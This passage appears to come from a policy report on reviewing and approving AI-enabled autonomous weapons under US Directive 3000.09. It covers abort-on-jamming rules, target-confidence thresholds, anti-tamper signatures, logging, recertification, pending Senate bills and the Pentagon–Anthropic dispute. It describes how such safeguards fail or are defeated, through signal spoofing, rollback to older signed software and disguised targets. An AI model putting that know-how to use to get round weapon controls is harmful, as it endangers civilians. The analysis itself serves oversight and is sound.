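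The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out safeguards of this kind. It took effect in January 2023, and President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 would require systems that operators can supervise and stop, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected its targets.

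The draft does not appear to have become law. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 in June, but a Senate vote to open debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House has its own version, and the two chambers would have to agree on one text.

### When the radio link fails

An engineer cannot implement "abandon the search when the link fails" without knowing what counts as a failure. Links drop briefly whenever a munition banks or passes behind a hill. To avoid needless aborts, the engineer might let it continue for 60 seconds without a signal, which the reviewer did not intend. At 30 metres per second, it would fly 1.8 kilometres in that time with nobody able to stop it.

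A usable requirement states the trigger, the response and the failure rate the reviewer will accept. For example, after three seconds without a valid signal, the munition must break off, disarm its warhead and land at a point the commander chose before launch. The failure rate must be below 1%. Testers can then cut the link at different moments in the flight, in 299 independent trials, and see whether the munition ever fails to respond as required. They should include the last seconds of the dive, when breaking off might send the munition into whatever is behind the tank. If the engineers want an exception for those seconds, the lawyer should agree to it.

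An enemy could defeat the safeguard by imitating the operator's signal, so that the munition keeps searching. More likely, troops will want the safeguard removed, because it lets an enemy with a cheap jammer send their munitions home. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from a US advocacy group, points out that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where no human can step in.

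Neither US document settles what the munition should do when jammed. The Department of Defense directive lists jamming among the causes of failure and tells designers to minimise the consequences, but it does not prescribe a response. Bill text on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, closely matches the Arms Control Association's description of the Senate draft. The bill text calls for manual control of jammed systems "when appropriate given system design". That wording could easily exempt this munition, since nobody can steer a drone through a jammed radio. The reviewer should therefore write the munition's response to jamming into the approval.

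### Limits on area, time and target type

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator. These limits keep the weapon away from places that nobody has checked for civilians. Testers can fly it towards the boundary in high wind and with satellite navigation jammed, and record where it turns back.

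The area limit fails if the munition miscalculates its own position. If the error can reach 500 metres, the software boundary has to lie at least 500 metres inside the area the commander has checked. A square of 10 by 10 kilometres then shrinks to 9 by 9, which cuts the search area by almost a fifth. That loss gives troops a reason to draw the original square too large.

A time limit that starts at launch can fail even when the clock works, because the information about the search area may already be old. If a surveillance drone's last images, taken 40 minutes before launch, showed an empty valley, a 30-minute search would end 70 minutes after those images were taken. Starting the clock when the last images were taken would be better, but the software can do this only if someone enters the correct time.

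To limit target types, the reviewer told the supplier to disable the modes for trucks and people. Removing them from the menu is not enough if the code is still on board, so testers should try to switch them back on with a maintenance laptop. Even a limit that works perfectly relies on the label the software assigns, so it will not protect a tractor that the model labels as a tank.

### A frozen model

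Freezing the model prevents the munition from learning in use and drifting from the version the testers examined. When testing ends, engineers can calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model file. The munition calculates the hash again at start-up and will not arm if the two hashes differ. Testers can check this by changing a single number in the file and trying to arm the munition.

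A matching fingerprint proves only that the model file is the same. A new camera or an update to the software that prepares the images can still change the results. The fingerprint should therefore cover all the software used from image capture to the decision to attack, and the approval should specify the camera.

Freezing also preserves the model's mistakes. The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram a system quickly and that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. It does not mention frozen models, but the army can meet both requirements by freezing the model between tested releases. Freezing is harder with a language model that runs on the supplier's servers, because the ministry may have no file to fingerprint. In that case, its contract should require the supplier to keep a named version unchanged.

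### A confidence threshold with a safe default

A recogniser usually gives each vehicle a confidence score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.95, the munition attacks only vehicles that score higher and otherwise keeps searching, which is the safe default. The directive sets no threshold, and under it minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so someone has to set a threshold and decide how many missed tanks are acceptable.

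Testers can show the reviewer how often the recogniser misses targets and misidentifies civilian objects at each setting. Suppose that at 0.80 it finds 90 of 100 tanks and mistakes 8 of 200 tractors (4%) for tanks, while at 0.95 it finds 70 tanks and mistakes two tractors (1%). If the errors are independent, a munition that passes 50 tractors has an 87% chance of attacking at least one at 0.80 and a 39% chance at 0.95, which is still far too high for farmland.

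The error rate also has to be per vehicle, not per image. If 1% of images of tractors score too high, and the camera takes ten independent images of each tractor, a rule that needs only one high score would lead to attacks on nearly 10% of tractors. Real images of the same tractor resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower. Requiring several high scores in a row would reduce it further.

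Thresholds fail most seriously on unfamiliar objects. The score is not a true probability, and a model can give 0.99 to a type of tractor that was missing from its training data. ARI warns that performance outside the training data degrades "unpredictably and without warning", so the reviewer cannot rely on unfamiliar objects getting low scores.

### Displays that help operators judge

A good display lets an operator judge a proposed attack before approving it. The directive requires interfaces that trained operators readily understand, that show the system's status and that clearly separate the operator's tasks from the system's. For this munition, the screen should show the camera image, the search boundary, the link status and the time left before the dive.

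Testers can also plant wrong targets among those that operators review, as they can plant errors in analysts' queues. They should count how many wrong targets and how many real ones the operators reject, since an operator who rejects everything also catches every error.

Displays don't help operators who approve targets too quickly to judge them. One person supervising 12 munitions, each proposing a target every two minutes, has ten seconds per target. Briefly disabling the approval button for each new target will prevent some reflexive clicks, but the operator can spend the pause looking at another screen. Limiting the number of munitions per operator is more reliable, and the planted errors can show where to set the limit.

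A clear display can also present old information as if it were current. During the US campaign against Iran in early 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), the technology scholar Kevin Baker believes Maven targeted the school because of outdated data. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but no longer was by 2016. "People failed to update a database," Baker wrote, "and other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal." If the screen had shown when someone last checked the building, an analyst might have had reason to doubt the data.

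A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders, for five years after enactment, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would catch many recognition errors, but it might not have saved the school, because an outdated source such as a paper map from 2015 would also meet the requirement.

### The means to abort

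An abort command can save civilians who come into view after launch. The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and the Senate draft requires a way to intervene or end an attack. Neither requirement helps much if the command arrives too late, so the reviewer should ask how long it takes to arrive.

Suppose the dive lasts eight seconds. The video reaches the operator one second late, the operator takes three seconds to recognise a farmer and press the button, the command takes another second to arrive, and the munition needs two seconds to pull up. That adds up to seven seconds, so the operator can save the farmer only if the farmer appears in the first second of the dive. Testers should measure these times with ordinary soldiers who do not know when the farmer will appear. If the margin is too small, engineers can make the munition circle once more before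 it dives.

Some senators expect the need for an override to fade. The committee largely based its draft on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons's office describes manual override as necessary until AI is about as reliable as "manned systems". The bill would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object.

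The exemption makes sense where supervision adds only delay. But a weapon can be more reliable on average and still make an error that any operator would have noticed, such as diving at a school bus. The comparison should therefore cover each setting and type of mistake separately.

### Protection against tampering

All these limits are software settings, so anyone who can change the software can remove them. The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity proportionate to the harm that interference could cause. A common protection is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The munition rejects any software without this signature.

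To test this, a team can act as if it had captured a munition and try to load an altered model onto it. The team should also try an older version with a genuine signature, from before the supplier disabled the mode for attacking people. If the older version loads, the munition has a serious flaw, even though the signature check worked as designed.

Code signatures do not help if an intruder changes the code before the supplier signs it, or if the enemy alters what the camera sees by putting tyres on its tanks. Whoever holds the signing key can change the weapon's software. If only the supplier holds the key, the army depends on the supplier for every correction.

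### Logs and an incident repository

Logs let investigators find out why the munition dived at a tractor, although they do not stop an attack. The bill, published on GovInfo, would require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions that are sufficient for a later review. The directive calls for auditable technology and for data collection after testing, but does not expressly require a log of each engagement.

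A useful log for this munition would contain the software version, the images and scores, the munition's position, the state of the link, every command from the operator, and the commander's information about civilians. Testers can check the log by giving it to investigators who did not watch the trial and asking them to reconstruct what happened.

The munition destroys itself when it succeeds, so it has to transmit its records before impact, and jamming could block them. Investigators can also misread the logs if the clocks on the munition and the operator's screen differ by a few seconds, because nobody could then tell whether the abort command came before the dive.

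The Senate draft would also create a central repository for incidents, which the Arms Control Association describes as tracking system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because a unit that aborts a dive at a tractor may treat it as bad luck, while ten such reports from different units point to a fault in the model. The repository would also need to record the number of flights, since three near misses in 30 flights are much more alarming than three in 3,000.

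Units may not report incidents if they expect blame or fear losing a weapon they like. Uploading incidents automatically from the logs would help, at least for aborts and lost links. Secret programmes would probably need a separate repository, which would make it harder to spot faults that their weapons share with unclassified ones.

### Who may set the limits

A supplier can also restrict what its customers do with a system. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude language models, loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion, describes the dispute with the Pentagon over these bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any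 lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before Hegseth's deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon wanted to be sure it could rely on Claude. US forces used the model in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and on the first day of the Iran campaign, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, so losing it during an operation was a practical concern. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. There is also a democratic argument that elected leaders and the commanders under them, not a private company, should decide how the country fights, within the law.

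Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The weaknesses that ARI describes lend some support to his concern about drones, and a supplier often knows its model's faults better than a reviewer does. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in court that the government's position gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

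The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet, argues that earlier policy left troops exposed by making them dependent on single suppliers.

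The clause on supplier control should mostly help legal reviewers, because test results might no longer apply if a supplier could update a model without telling anyone. The clause does not rule out a government-approved fail-safe, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may no longer be able to act on its own to switch off the affected function. Contracts therefore need to provide a fast way to report faults and an official who can approve a shutdown at any hour.

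A contractual ban on certain uses does not by itself let the supplier disable anything. It also gives limited protection, because a supplier usually cannot see what a customer does on a classified network. The Pentagon could reply that a company can train its restrictions into the model, where testers may not find them.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate designation under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" manipulation of Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude.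 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

Someone still has to decide which uses are acceptable, however the courts rule on the designations. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, give separate assessments of the memorandum. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits, while Horowitz asks how the United States gains from losing a leading AI company's technology. The Senate draft covers the same two subjects as Anthropic's restrictions. It would ban certain monitoring and targeting of people in the United States, and lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg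 Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). The second ban is looser than Anthropic's because a weapon that chooses its own targets could still comply with it.

An "any lawful use" contract also makes the legal review more important. The supplier's terms no longer prevent staff from moving an office language model into targeting, so only the ministry's own rules can stop them.

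## Getting senior approval for autonomous weapons in the United States

Directive 3000.09 requires three of the Pentagon's top officials to approve certain autonomous weapon systems, once before formal development and again before fielding. This senior review is in addition to the legal review and the ordinary purchasing decisions.

The rules may already have changed. President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No updated text had become public by early December, so the last published version is the one the Department of Defense issued in January 2023.

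The White House memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the Pentagon only has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense. Yearly reviews could keep the definitions up to date with the technology, but each review is also an opportunity to loosen them.

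### Which weapons need the review

A weapon with autonomous functions escapes the senior review in four cases:

- It is only semi-autonomous, which means that it engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.
- It defends a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise it, and it may fire only at objects, not at people.
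- It protects uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and only by firing at objects.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming a drone's radio.

An exempt weapon still needs a legal review and realistic testing. Pentagon purchasing rules should also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. But the service that wants the weapon makes the first judgment about its category, and the Pentagon's specialists advise on that judgment only when the service asks.

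The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms, cyber tools or anything that is not a weapon system. Maven therefore probably needs no senior review, even if it proposes every target in a campaign. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap in the directive, but it would also send the three officials a great deal of software that changes every few weeks, so they would need to delegate most of the work.

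### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

The directive includes a flowchart for determining which weapons need senior approval. Suppose the US Navy wants a gun for a crewed warship that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The first question is whether an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon, or whether the Navy intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous one. Neither is true, because the gun is new and picks its own targets. The second question is whether it is a supervised weapon that fires at objects to defend people against sudden or massed attacks. The gun fits that description, so it is exempt from senior approval.

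The exemption makes sense because a missile may arrive before a sailor could approve each shot. It covers only this use. The Navy would need a senior review if it also wanted the gun to fire at swimmers near the hull, because the targets would then include people.

The loitering munition that searches open desert for tanks does need a senior review, even though an operator can call it off by radio. It is not semi-autonomous under the directive, which requires a specific target group to be a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A model of tank does not qualify, so if the US Army wanted the munition, its programme office could not call it semi-autonomous on the grounds that a soldier chooses the type of target and draws the search area. The munition also fails the two questions on defence, because it goes looking for targets, and the last question, because it carries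 an explosive.

The Army could avoid the review by changing how soldiers use the munition. If an operator picks out one tank formation on a surveillance video and the munition attacks only that formation, it is semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes a harder case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a formation that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The cautious answer is that they may not unless they can tell those tanks from any others in the area, because otherwise the drones are choosing the targets.

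A weapon's category depends on both what it can do and how the armed forces intend to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to engage. Used that way, the drones are semi-autonomous and exempt from senior approval. The directive makes combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or for a particular task, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval. The temptation to do this will be greatest when the enemy jams the link to the weapon and the operator can no longer decide whether it engages.

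### What the three officials have to see

The head of a military department, the commander of US Special Operations Command or the director of a defence agency submits the weapon for review. Formal development begins after engineers have a preliminary design and have reduced the main technical risks. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, including prototypes that troops use in operations. Weapons bought through a fast purchasing route therefore still need review, although tests, exercises and experiments can go ahead without the second approval.

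| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
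| Risks | The design and planned use take account of non-targets and limit failures | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the system under those conditions |
| Legal review | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review of the weapon |

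The officials mostly judge plans at the first stage and evidence at the second. For the munition, the army would first have to explain how it will limit the search area, then show that ordinary soldiers can set that limit correctly. The directive does not state how reliable the weapon has to be, so the officials have to decide whether an error rate is acceptable. The reviewing lawyer makes a similar judgment, but the officials can also weigh military need and political risk.

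Lawyers conduct both legal reviews in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel. The officials must verify that the lawyers have completed a review, but the directive does not expressly require a favourable conclusion. Elsewhere it instructs the services to support only systems that are consistent with the law, so an unlawful weapon should not reach the officials. An updated directive could remove the doubt by requiring a favourable opinion and attaching the lawyers' conditions to the approval. That would also help with a weakness in the ordinary US process, where the reviewing lawyer can recommend limits but generally cannot impose them. If the three officials approved the munition only for open desert, the army would probably have to return to them before using it in farmland.

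A working group helps the officials prepare. Its members come from the policy, research and purchasing offices, the General Counsel, the AI office, the operational test office and the Joint Staff, and include the Joint Chiefs chairman's legal counsel. Contractors cannot be members. The 2023 revision created the group partly because programme offices had not known how to start a review under the 2012 version. The group only advises, but it may be the one place where lawyers, testers and AI specialists examine a file together. Deep staff cuts at the test office are likely to weaken the group's advice on test results.

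The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the officials who would normally sign can request the waiver. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the officials to carry out the missed review later. A separate legal review is still required. If troops needed a munition within days, the army's lawyers would have to examine it first, though perhaps with only part of the test evidence. A waiver that expired after, say, six months would meet the urgent need without letting a weapon that missed the senior review stay in the arsenal permanently.

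### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how forces use the weapon.

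A human "in the loop" approves each attack, while a human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it. The directive requires neither for every weapon, and the senior review exists so that officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they decide what type of target a weapon may attack, where it may search and for how long. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Horowitz as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

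In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's 2023 text does not require this. The official may have been describing current practice, which a later administration could change without amending the directive.

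The vague standard has practical advantages. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make the ship's gun nearly useless against a volley of missiles, while a rule loose enough for the gun would be far too loose for a munition that searches farmland for targets. But officials could call either a two-minute or a 30-minute search appropriate, and nobody could show from the text that they were wrong. Requiring three named officials to take responsibility for the decision probably restrains the armed forces more than the standard does.

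### What outsiders know about approvals

Outsiders do not know how many weapons the officials have reviewed, how many they have refused or how long a review takes. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

According to a Just Security article, the United States is not reported to have fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon is not known to have denied fielding one. The article infers from the directive that the military does not currently authorise such weapons. That inference is weak, because the officials could have approved one in secret under the published rules. Some projects may need the officials' approval in future, such as Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

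Congress is entitled to more information than the public. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon met its September deadline, the committees should have heard about the new text by early October, though the public had not. These reports let a few members of Congress question individual approvals, but they do not let outside experts check whether the reviews are any good.

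### The case for speed and Senator Gallego's concerns

NSPM-11 calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Some evidence about competitors comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which reported that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Slow approval, like slow testing, could also leave a US weapon's software outdated on delivery.

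Pentagon officials make the same argument about defence against drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not tolerate slow bureaucracy while the threat moves quickly. But this threat gives little reason to weaken the senior review, because supervised weapons that shoot down drones attacking a base are already exempt, as are those that only jam them. The case for speed applies more to offensive weapons, where mistakes are also more likely to kill civilians.

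Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allied governments might respond by restricting US access to bases and airspace. He also warned that an adversary could deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon fielded too quickly. His six questions included whether the Pentagon had studied that risk, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June. He had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

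The point about bases is most likely to persuade a Pentagon that wants to move fast, because it concerns the military's own ability to fight. It is also plausible, since an enemy that captured a munition and learned which tractors it mistakes for tanks could leave a few of those tractors near an allied village to draw a strike. But Gallego was objecting to an update nobody had seen, and a faster process need not be a weaker one. NSPM-11 itself requires rigorous testing and AI systems that are reliable, robust and controllable.

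Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That trust is reasonable for faults that would endanger troops or cause a mission to fail, but less so for errors that harm only civilians. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long senior reviews take. If most of the delay comes from contracts and testing, removing the review would save little time.

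### Putting the review into statute

The defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, but a statute would bind him. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. The House version would instead direct the Pentagon to update its own policy, taking many of the same issues into account, and would leave the details to the department. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a 27 July motion to take up the bill as the last Senate action.

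The Coons and Reed bill behind this draft shows that putting the review into law could also weaken it. The committee may not have kept every detail, but three are worth checking in any final text:

- The U.S. Senate bill names the under secretary for research and engineering as the sole approving official at both stages. That official would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding, and the under secretary for policy would have no role. The current holder, Emil Michael, is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose job is to get new technology adopted.
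- The same official could temporarily waive the updated legal review before fielding, even for more than a year, if the military was deploying the system in a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". Pentagon policy would still call for a legal review, but the statute would not insist on one when civilians were most at risk.
- The bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which could bring in software like Maven. But its exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so Pentagon lawyers could argue that Maven remains outside.

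In other ways, the bill is stricter than the directive. Each approval would last only three years, and the defence committees would receive a yearly report until 2037 on how the process works.

The bill would also do little to clarify human judgment. It sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on how dangerous a failure would be, but does not explain how much more judgment a dangerous weapon requires. The committee's draft is more specific, requiring supervision and a means of stopping an attack. It also requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", echoing the title of a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). These requirements make judgment possible, but they do not give an overloaded operator time to exercise it.

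The main argument against legislating is that a law is harder to update than a directive. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, and Congress rarely amends a law that quickly. The best approach would probably be a statute that requires the review, specifies the approving officials and mandates reports to Congress, with definitions and test methods left to a directive that the Pentagon updates each year.

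### A new command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) describes it in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command. The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command.

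In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that requires officials to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of the year, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

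The new command could affect weapons reviews, although none of the deadlines Vincent reports concerns them. The 2023 directive lists who must submit autonomous weapons for senior review, and the command is not on the list because it did not exist then. If it gains the power to buy weapons, the Pentagon should add it, as it did for Special Operations Command. Otherwise, officials could disagree about whether the command or one of the services has to request the review.

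The other question is who would do the command's legal reviews. A single legal team could compare evidence from all the services and notice that the army's munition and the navy's drone boat share a faulty recognition model. But the command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned capabilities, so lawyers who worked only for its commander would face the same pressure as a brigade lawyer whose commander wants a new drone. They could prepare the file and leave the final opinion to lawyers in the services or the General Counsel's office. The Pentagon could settle both questions before the command starts work, because the first yearly review of the directive should be due around September 2027.

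## Recertifying a system after fielding

The yearly review that President Trump ordered covers the text of Directive 3000.09, not each weapon approved under it. If officials approved a loitering munition in 2027, the Pentagon could revise the directive every year for a decade without anyone reviewing the munition again. Recertification is a new decision that a fielded system may stay in use, so it would require officials to review the munition again.

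Rules can call for a recertification decision on a fixed date, after a change, or when monitoring reveals a problem. The legal rules mostly call for one after a change, and neither Article 36 nor the 2023 directive sets a fixed renewal date.

| Rule | What prompts a new decision | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | A change that makes the weapon new again, or new treaty obligations | Whether its use would be lawful |
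| UK legal review | Any change in use or capability | Whether its use would be lawful |
| US Army legal review | A modification that substantially changes the intended use or expected effects | Whether its use would be lawful |
| US senior review | A modified version that falls outside the earlier approval | Whether to develop and field the new version |
| US software authorisation | Traditionally an expiry date, now sometimes continuous checks | Whether the security risk is acceptable |
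| US nuclear weapons assessment | Every year | Whether each type is still safe and reliable |

Britain's promise is the broadest of the legal rules because its phrase "any change" could include a minor software update. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's AI directive, also covers assurance of quality, safety, security and ethics throughout a system's life, which may reveal problems between legal reviews.

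Requiring a new review only when a weapon is modified works for an artillery shell but not for a recognition system, whose performance can decline without any modification. A state that knew its system had got worse and kept using it would struggle to claim that it was ensuring respect for the Geneva Conventions, as common Article 1 requires. But the state would first have to discover the decline, and a rule that applies only after a modification gives it no reason to check.

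### When a modified weapon needs US approval again

Under the Department of Defense directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those of the approved version that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Senior officials must then approve the new version before formal development and again before fielding.

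The directive does not define "substantially", and the service that wants the update has an interest in calling it small. The requirement for a separate legal review still applies.

The text covers modified versions of a system, but it does not clearly require a new senior review if the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the software stays the the same. The evidence behind the approval would still be out of date. Commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, which should stop them from taking a munition approved for desert use into farmland. It is harder to decide whether using it against disguised tanks in the desert is consistent with that approval.

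The directive addresses this case through monitoring, which the three officials check for before fielding. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must identify when changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing.

Software changes need their own tests. Testers have to check the critical safety features and find out whether the change has added any operating states, such as searching, diving or returning. Suppose an update lets a munition resume its search after it aborts a dive. The update adds a new transition between existing states, and the directive says such a change may require operational tests of the whole system.

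These provisions lead to more testing but don't automatically trigger a new approval. The directive doesn't expressly require anyone to send the results back to the three officials or the lawyers, and it sets no deadline for the tests. It also makes the operational test office responsible for setting standards for collecting data after fielding, and that office has lost about half of its civilian staff.

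The bill by Senators Coons and Reed would add the missing expiry date by limiting each approval to three years. Until Congress passes this or a similar bill, the original reviewer can include an expiry date in the recommended conditions and ask the officials to adopt it.

### Expiry dates for software and nuclear weapons

The Pentagon already sets expiry dates on network security approvals. An authority to operate has traditionally lasted no more than three years, after which an official has to accept the security risks again. Since 2022 the Pentagon has also offered continuous authorisation. A team that has it can release new versions without a separate decision each time, provided it constantly monitors its security controls, actively defends the system and builds its software through an approved process.

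The number of software versions is likely to grow. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported on guidance for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September. If AI tools let engineers rewrite targeting software every week, a reviewer who insists on fully reviewing each version will either block the updates or stop reviewing them carefully.

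Continuous authorisation works for security because automated scanners can find many of the faults, such as an outdated component with a known weakness. It is less suitable for AI weapons because a scanner cannot tell whether the vehicle in an image was a tractor. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has self-assessment questions with a similar limit. It asks project teams whether they have a continuous monitoring plan for "AI-related security risks" and which official authorises deployment. A team could answer both questions well and still field a recogniser that endangers farmers by misidentifying their tractors.

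The yearly assessment of US nuclear weapons comes closer to recertification. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so it needs other evidence that its ageing warheads still work. Section 2525 of Title 50 of the US Code requires the heads of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command to assess the stockpile every year. The laboratory heads report on the safety, reliability and performance of each type of weapon, and on whether the country needs to resume explosive tests. They must also use "red teams", groups of experts who challenge the findings. The reports go to the defence and energy secretaries, then to the president and Congress.

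The annual warhead assessment is technical, not legal. Unlike a target recogniser, a warhead ages slowly, and an enemy cannot make it less reliable by repainting vehicles. But two features of the assessment would be useful for AI weapons. Named people must give a judgment every year, even if nobody has reported a fault, and someone else is assigned to try to prove them wrong.

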